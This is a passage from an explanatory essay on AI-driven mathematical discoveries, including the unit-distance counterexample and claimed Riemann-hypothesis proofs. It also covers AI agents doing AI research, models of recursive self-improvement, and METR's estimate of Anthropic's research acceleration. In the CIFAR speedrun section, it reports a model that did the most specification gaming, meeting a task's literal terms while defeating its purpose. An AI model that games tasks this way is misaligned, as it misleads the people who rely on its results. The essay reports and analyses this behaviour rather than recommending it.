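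Suppose each added dimension multiplies the number of points by at most 1,000 and the number of unit-distance pairs by at least 1,100. Then n points form at least about n^(log 1,100 / log 1,000), or n^1.014, such pairs, however many dimensions there are. The real advantage per dimension is far smaller, but any fixed advantage keeps the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

Most of the parts were already known. The fields come from a 1960s theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce suitable numbers in a field. Others had used such sequences of fields for error-correcting codes and for packing spheres. Alon and colleagues identify the new step as letting the number of dimensions grow without limit in this problem. Will Sawin, one of the nine co-authors, explains that people missed it because the natural way to generalise the grid is to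 choose one field and take more and more points from it. This gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to try a sequence of fields.

### How large a step was it?

The co-authors disagree about how original the proof is. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Jacob Tsimerman, who has since won a Fields Medal and announced a move to OpenAI, had briefly looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of letting the dimensions grow, but such constructions are intimidating and often fail. He doesn't find any step very surprising in hindsight, but warns that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

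Melanie Matchett Wood believes the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them to work on the problem for as long as they spent on the AI's proof. Nobody had a reason to do so, because most experts believed the conjecture. She also objects that the original write-up omitted closely related earlier work.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. This measure resembles surprisal, with a community of experts as the earlier system. The hints here might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the standard grid, and to try fields of increasing degree (that is, more dimensions) while keeping the primes small.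 Gowers guesses that these hints are fairly short in total. He thinks Guth and Katz's 2010 proof about a related Erdős problem would need many more, because it used several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the question.

A second system offers some support for this guess. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a harness that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had produced a 22-page draft with the same central architecture as OpenAI's proof. The model predates OpenAI's announcement, so it is unlikely to have learned the answer in training. But the researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, so the test is weak evidence of how often a system would find such an idea when nobody knows the answer.

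Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon reused the approach, applying related techniques to the sum-product conjecture. Adding pairs of numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 different sums, while multiplying them gives 9 different products. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. Erdős expected that, for large sets, at least one of the two counts would always be close to its maximum. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than he expected, but the conjecture remains open for whole numbers.

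### Claims from the autumn of 2026

Later AI results are more impressive, but experts have had less time to examine them. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth fluid flow can break down. This version covers fluids subject to an outside force. On the same day Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related results. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleges that an OpenAI researcher pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which the researcher denies. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result. Because the two teams released their September results on the same day, the necessary ideas were probably already available.

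On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, which it groups into 372 families of results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's claim that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) reports that about 4,000 problems were attempted. If each family settled one problem, about 9% of the attempts led to a published result. Without the other attempts, nobody can tell how many produced a wrong proof that looked right. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Siobhan Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn. The summary does not identify them.

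Some developers have disclosed more about their failures. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%. In August an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic reported that the model's first 650 ideas had all failed. Checking for earlier work is also difficult. In December 2025 Price and his collaborator Kevin Barreto announced an AI solution to Erdős problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a solution in 1977.

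The best-understood result in the October release is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the line with real part 1/2. These zeros govern how the primes are distributed. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, stating only that the zeros stay at least a fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that a proof would. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relies on, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

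On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the generalised hypothesis for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, was also verified, but not the wider conjectures. As of 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication and a wait of at least two years.

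The theorem is therefore almost certainly true, but hardly anyone knows how the proof works. Alpöge began with Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's part, and that his account of it "might make zero sense". A machine-written version in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that no one can yet say whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere. It also reports that mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

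### Grading the discoveries

The table applies the graded scale to these cases, separating where each discovery came from and what it has done since.

| Discovery | Origin | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | Selection of a known kind of move | A famous example, but a single move is not a reusable strategy |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Composition | Four grandmasters learned to apply some of them |
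| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Composition, with a small method change in the search program | A version without complex numbers |
| DiscoRL's learning rule | Method change within a form that people fixed | Worked on games outside the search |
| Random walk for problem 1196 | Transfer | Abstraction: shorter proofs and several more results |
| Unit distance counterexample | Transfer and composition | Progress on the sum-product conjecture |
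| Quasi-Riemann proof | Composition | Many theorems that had depended on the full hypothesis |
| Riemann proof | Unclear until people understand it | Settles theorems that assumed the hypothesis, but no known technique yet |

Transfer is the hardest grade to assign because it depends on how far apart two fields are, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The unit distance proof, for example, can accurately be described in two ways. It is a transfer from algebraic number theory to geometry if fields are separated by who usually works on them. If they are separated by their mathematics, the proof generalises an old construction within one subject. Erdős's own grid already relied on sums of two squares, which belong to number theory, and Noga Alon had remarked that problems of this kind are closely tied to number theory and algebraic geometry.

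A tool also rarely fits a new problem without changes, and the changes may be more original than the borrowing. Number fields were an obvious thing to try, and Tsimerman had tried them. The unusual decision was to keep the primes fixed and let the fields grow, and calling the proof a transfer overlooks that decision.

Experts also find more precedents once they know what to look for. Before May 2026 few people would have connected sphere packing with unit distances, but Alon and colleagues could list a series of related constructions soon afterwards. Classifying a discovery after the fact therefore tends to understate its novelty. To reduce this bias, researchers could ask experts who have not seen the proof to estimate how likely each of several approaches is to work.

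### New theorems and new methods

In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, said that he had seen no genuinely new idea or concept from a language model. His claim about ideas is now hard to maintain. Experts had overlooked the walk used to solve problem 1196 since Erdős's first paper on primitive sets in 1935, and they have already applied it to other problems. OpenAI's 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication also departed from the usual approach. A sceptic could call these old tools in new places, but by that standard many admired human proofs would contain no new ideas either.

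The second half has held up better. A new concept would be a definition or theory that later work can build on, such as the complex numbers. None of the AI proofs that people have understood so far has clearly introduced one. The random walk comes closest, but its human co-authors turned it into a general method, and two people independently found the explicit formula for the weights that the walk leaves unchanged.

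This matters because mathematicians value famous problems partly for the techniques they expect a solution to require. In March Tao, also a Fields medallist, told an interviewer that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between distant areas. If a system can prove such a theorem by a very long combination of known methods, mathematicians would get the theorem without learning a new technique. Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. Bloom expects some geometers to be disappointed that the counterexample introduced no powerful new geometric tools. Guth and Katz's proof, by comparison, had brought new tools into geometry that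 solved many other problems.

Gowers does not think the gap will last. He bets that progress in AI mathematics will not plateau soon, and guesses that models will soon be good at building theories and formulating definitions. The Riemann proof will be an early test. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explanation of the proof's methods. If mathematicians can isolate the chain of transformations and use it to prove the hypothesis for functions beyond the Dirichlet family, they will have a new technique as well as a theorem.

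## Inventing AI research methods and the effect on the pace of progress

A new technique in AI research can make the AI system that found it better at searching, whereas a new technique in number theory can settle further theorems but doesn't improve the system. If an agent invents an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) that halves training time, its developers can test twice as many ideas on the same machines, and may train a better agent to propose them. The compiler that compiled itself stopped improving because its faster version produced the same output, but a better AI researcher should produce better research, so each improvement could lead to another.

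Small experiments can lead to improvements in large systems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that contributions such as the Muon optimiser have been used in frontier-scale models like GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. By April 2026, the contest credited four recent entries to AI agents. METR warns that the agents may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data, so the entries are weak evidence of invention.

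### Two research projects from start to finish

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research projects. They used what they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper and the people who wrote that paper grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders have already spent months on the question.

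One project was to find out how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was to develop a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 of model usage, extra GPU credits and full web access. On a conference scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave the papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject).

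The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help, apart from one bug in their harness. Their initial hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers. Kirgis and colleagues identified five failures in how the agents pursued them:

- They misjudged how good publishable research has to be.
- They responded uncreatively to flaws in their research design.
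- They did not back out of dead ends effectively.
- They managed time and money poorly, leaving more than half of the model budget unspent.
- They drifted from their instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it after small or artificial tests, and fell back on something weaker. If a test is so small that it detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that drops each idea after one failed test will reject three good ideas in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 34%). Poor testing can therefore make an agent look short of ideas.

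The agents also had an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generation-verification gap, which training could exploit. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

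A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness produced nearly all the same failures, so the first harness was probably not the main cause. The experiment still covered only two research questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. Before the experiment, twelve of the project's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about engineering. Of the 11 who answered, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

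### Inventing one component

An agent that can't manage a whole project might still invent a useful component. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in which an agent has to improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as its optimiser or training objective. The agent sees the code of at least three human methods and can edit only the part it has to improve. Limits on model size stop it from winning with a bigger model.

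Each method has to work in at least three settings, and the task score is the geometric mean across them. If there were only two settings, a method that scored 90 in one and 10 in the other would get 30 instead of the ordinary average of 50. The table compares the scores from the agents' first test with those of the version they submitted after up to three tests.

| System | First test | Final submission |
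|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| Best human methods | – | 42.6 |

Although the best human methods scored higher on average, some models beat them on the 13 tasks in optimisation and theory. Opus scored 50.1, GPT-5.4 45.4 and Gemini 42.9, compared with 41.3 for the best human methods. Developers have since replaced all five models with stronger ones, so the overall gap may now be smaller.

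Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had seen and presented the result as new. This recombination counts as composition on the graded scale of novelty. Truly new components were rare, and the agents usually gave no reason why these should help.

Repeated sampling and longer experimentation improved results on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, results stayed below those of the best human method. Lyu and colleagues also tried an evolutionary search and further training on the results of experiments. Both maintained or raised scores in the settings available to the agent, but scores fell in a hidden setting.

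In another test, the agents chose how to divide a fixed amount of computation among trial runs of small and large models. AI researchers often face this problem, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Only GPT-5.4 did better when given this choice, and it used little of the available computation. Background reading and web search gave modest gains at best, so the agents' main weakness was probably deciding what to test and what to conclude.

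### Contests and problems with a score

Agents do better when every attempt gets a reliable score, though a better score doesn't necessarily mean a new idea. The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents without internet access on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the winning techniques resembled published ones. The models therefore differed greatly in how well they chose, combined and tested known ideas.

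A similar contest uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to reduce the time needed to train a network to 94% accuracy on one graphics processor. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds, so the researchers let them start from an older solution that took 2.59 seconds. Claude Fable 5 was the fastest and also did the most specification gaming (following a task's literal instructions while defeating its purpose). A faster time could therefore come from a new idea, careful tuning or a loophole, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

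The strongest result for agents comes from a problem in AI safety. The task is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels and still get the performance that correct labels would give. The score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% with correct labels, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to a student score of 64.6% and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%. Anthropic reports that two of its researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four earlier methods. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This shows how far agents can get on a real research problem when they can measure success automatically, which the agents in the shadow evaluations could not do. It doesn't compare human and machine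 invention, because the researchers were tuning known methods.

### Who has the ideas inside a laboratory

Developers can observe stronger models on real projects, but they choose what to publish. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to run finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would explain part of the rise.

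The report also covered where the ideas behind recent models came from, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they identified for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

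These are personal recollections, and it's hard to divide credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. The recollections suggest that agents had begun contributing to new methods in at least one area by November, though people remained the main source. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review.

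### A model of the feedback

Even if agents only recombine known methods, they could speed up progress considerably. A simple model shows when the feedback would make progress accelerate. Let A be the capability of AI systems, measured so that doubling A doubles the research they can do. If I is the research input, the growth rate of A is

g = c × I^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes the returns to extra research. If λ is 1, doubling the input doubles the growth rate, but if extra researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the easier improvements run out. With the same input, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

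If AI systems do the research, I is proportional to A, so g is proportional to A^(λ − β). Define r = λ/β. Each doubling of A then takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. With λ = 1, this factor is about 1.35 for r = 0.7 and 0.89 for r = 1.2. At r = 1 every doubling takes the same time. The table gives the total time in years if the first doubling takes one year.

| Doublings of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
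|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 53.5 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 20 | 8.3 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | 9.2 |

With r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite after about 9.2 years. No physical system can do that, so either r must fall below 1 or progress must hit a ceiling. But we can't tell from this argument where the ceiling would be. In the model, ten doublings take just over six years and make the systems 1,024 times as capable. With r = 0.7, the model has no ceiling, but progress becomes very slow.

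In this model, new methods affect the pace of progress mainly by changing β. If researchers keep recombining the same parts, the best combinations may run out, which would raise β. A new kind of method adds parts to combine, much as a new ingredient adds more to Jones's cookbook than another draw from the old recipes does. But r can exceed 1 without radically new methods, as long as useful combinations remain plentiful and agents can test them with few resources.

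*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), by two METR researchers and seven economists, develops a more detailed series of models. In their METR note on the paper, they explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in conflicting ways. Some mean any feedback from a model's capabilities to further improvements. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, which in the simple model above means r greater than 1. Others require growth without human involvement. Recursive self-improvement has already started under the broadest definition but may never happen under the stricter ones.

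The note says the most uncertain relationship is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. The paper suggests values for its parameters, but the two researchers call them a very loose first draft, so neither 0.7 nor 1.2 should be treated as a measurement of r. They consider several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but find none of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

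### When computing power is scarce

In the model, AI capability is the only input to research, but researchers also need computers to run experiments. Suppose the research input is A^0.5 × K^0.5, where K is the computing power available for experiments. If K stays fixed, the system with r = 1.2 slows down instead of accelerating, with each doubling of A taking 1.26 times as long as the last. For the system with r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.90 times as long as the last.

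The effect is stronger if each AI researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power. Once all of it is in use, extra AI researchers add nothing, and progress depends on how fast K grows. If K doubles every year, A eventually doubles every 1/r years, which is 10 months for r = 1.2 and 17 months for r = 0.7. Neither case leads to an explosion.

Better methods can loosen this limit. An optimiser that halves the computing power needed for a training run has the same effect on experiments as doubling the number of machines, at least for research that consists of such runs. In OpenAI's survey of its researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. This suggests that computing power is not the only thing limiting their work, but the question was hypothetical, and people may not know what they would really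 give up.

A similar limit applies to any part of research that AI does not speed up. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describe it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Speeding up half of a project's work a hundredfold makes the whole project only 1.98 times as fast, and speeding up 80% of the work by the same factor makes it 4.8 times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI's poor performance on open-ended research may be one bottleneck, but they don't know whether progress at the frontier depends on that kind of research. They disclose that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improvement, and say they recruited some collaborators who don't share it.

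### How much Anthropic has accelerated

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an unusually detailed outside estimate of how fast a developer is progressing. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR defines acceleration as the current rate of improvement on well-specified tasks compared with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. This measure includes improvement from every cause, not just AI.

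The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the range of results under different analysis choices. The table adds METR's overall judgement and the staff's estimates.

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
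| The same, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, and 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity, relative to working without AI | About 12 times |

The figure is lower when it includes all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where agents have the clearest advantage, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. The acceleration would also look larger if progress in the comparison period was unusually slow.

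METR is confident that the company's training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 unit to 2, for example, AI would have added about 0.8 units and other causes 0.2. METR calls the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

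The staff's twelvefold estimate came from informal polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. The estimate could still be consistent with the overall figure, because by Amdahl's law a twelvefold speed-up on about 55% of the work, and no speed-up on the rest, would double the overall pace. METR's Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the code is of similar quality, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and his estimate is for a researcher's output rather than the pace at which models improve.

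Anthropic's own estimates have been somewhat lower than METR's 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released, so the difference doesn't show that the pace rose between the two reports.

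In its August risk report, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and an acknowledgment that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate review of the risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

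METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. More seriously, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Outsiders can see that both organisations favour similar numbers, but they can't check the strongest evidence for them.

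### What a doubled pace says about r

A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.7, λ is 1, and better tools double the research input once. The growth rate doubles immediately and then declines as improvements become harder to find. It returns to its old level only after A has grown about fivefold, so progress could look much faster for a long time even though the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration. AECI also can't simply replace A in the formula, because a given rise in benchmark scores doesn't correspond to a known increase in research ability.

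To estimate r, researchers would need to see whether the pace of progress keeps rising as models improve, after allowing for changes in staff, computing power and how widely people use the tools. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted much of the relevant analysis, so outsiders can't use it to estimate r.

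### Which forecasts need new methods

A forecast that AI developers will keep progressing at about twice their earlier rate could come true through faster recombination, tuning and engineering alone. The speedruns show that models can differ greatly in those skills without inventing anything fundamental. METR's interviews also support this, since staff said AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

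Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. For that to happen, agents must be able to design convincing tests and abandon bad ideas, and they did both badly in the shadow evaluations. They must also be able to choose good questions, which people did for them in those evaluations. They may not need to invent a new kind of method, because a research programme can make a lot of progress with known ones. An extrapolation like this also assumes that the remaining tasks will be as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

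Forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration depend on r staying above 1. Kapoor and Narayanan expect work on easily checked tasks to speed up progress in narrow areas, such as efficiency, but not to cause explosive progress overall. If they are right, self-sustaining acceleration would require agents that can do open-ended research. If frontier progress comes mostly from improving measurable scores, faster recombination could be enough to sustain acceleration until useful combinations run short or become too expensive to test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

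People could also keep supplying the new ideas while AI does the rest. If finding an idea takes people 3 months of a 12-month project, and AI does the other 9 months of work almost instantly, the project becomes at most four times as fast. A forecast of a threefold acceleration could then be right even if AI never produced an original idea. A tenfold acceleration would require AI to find the ideas itself or help people find them much faster.
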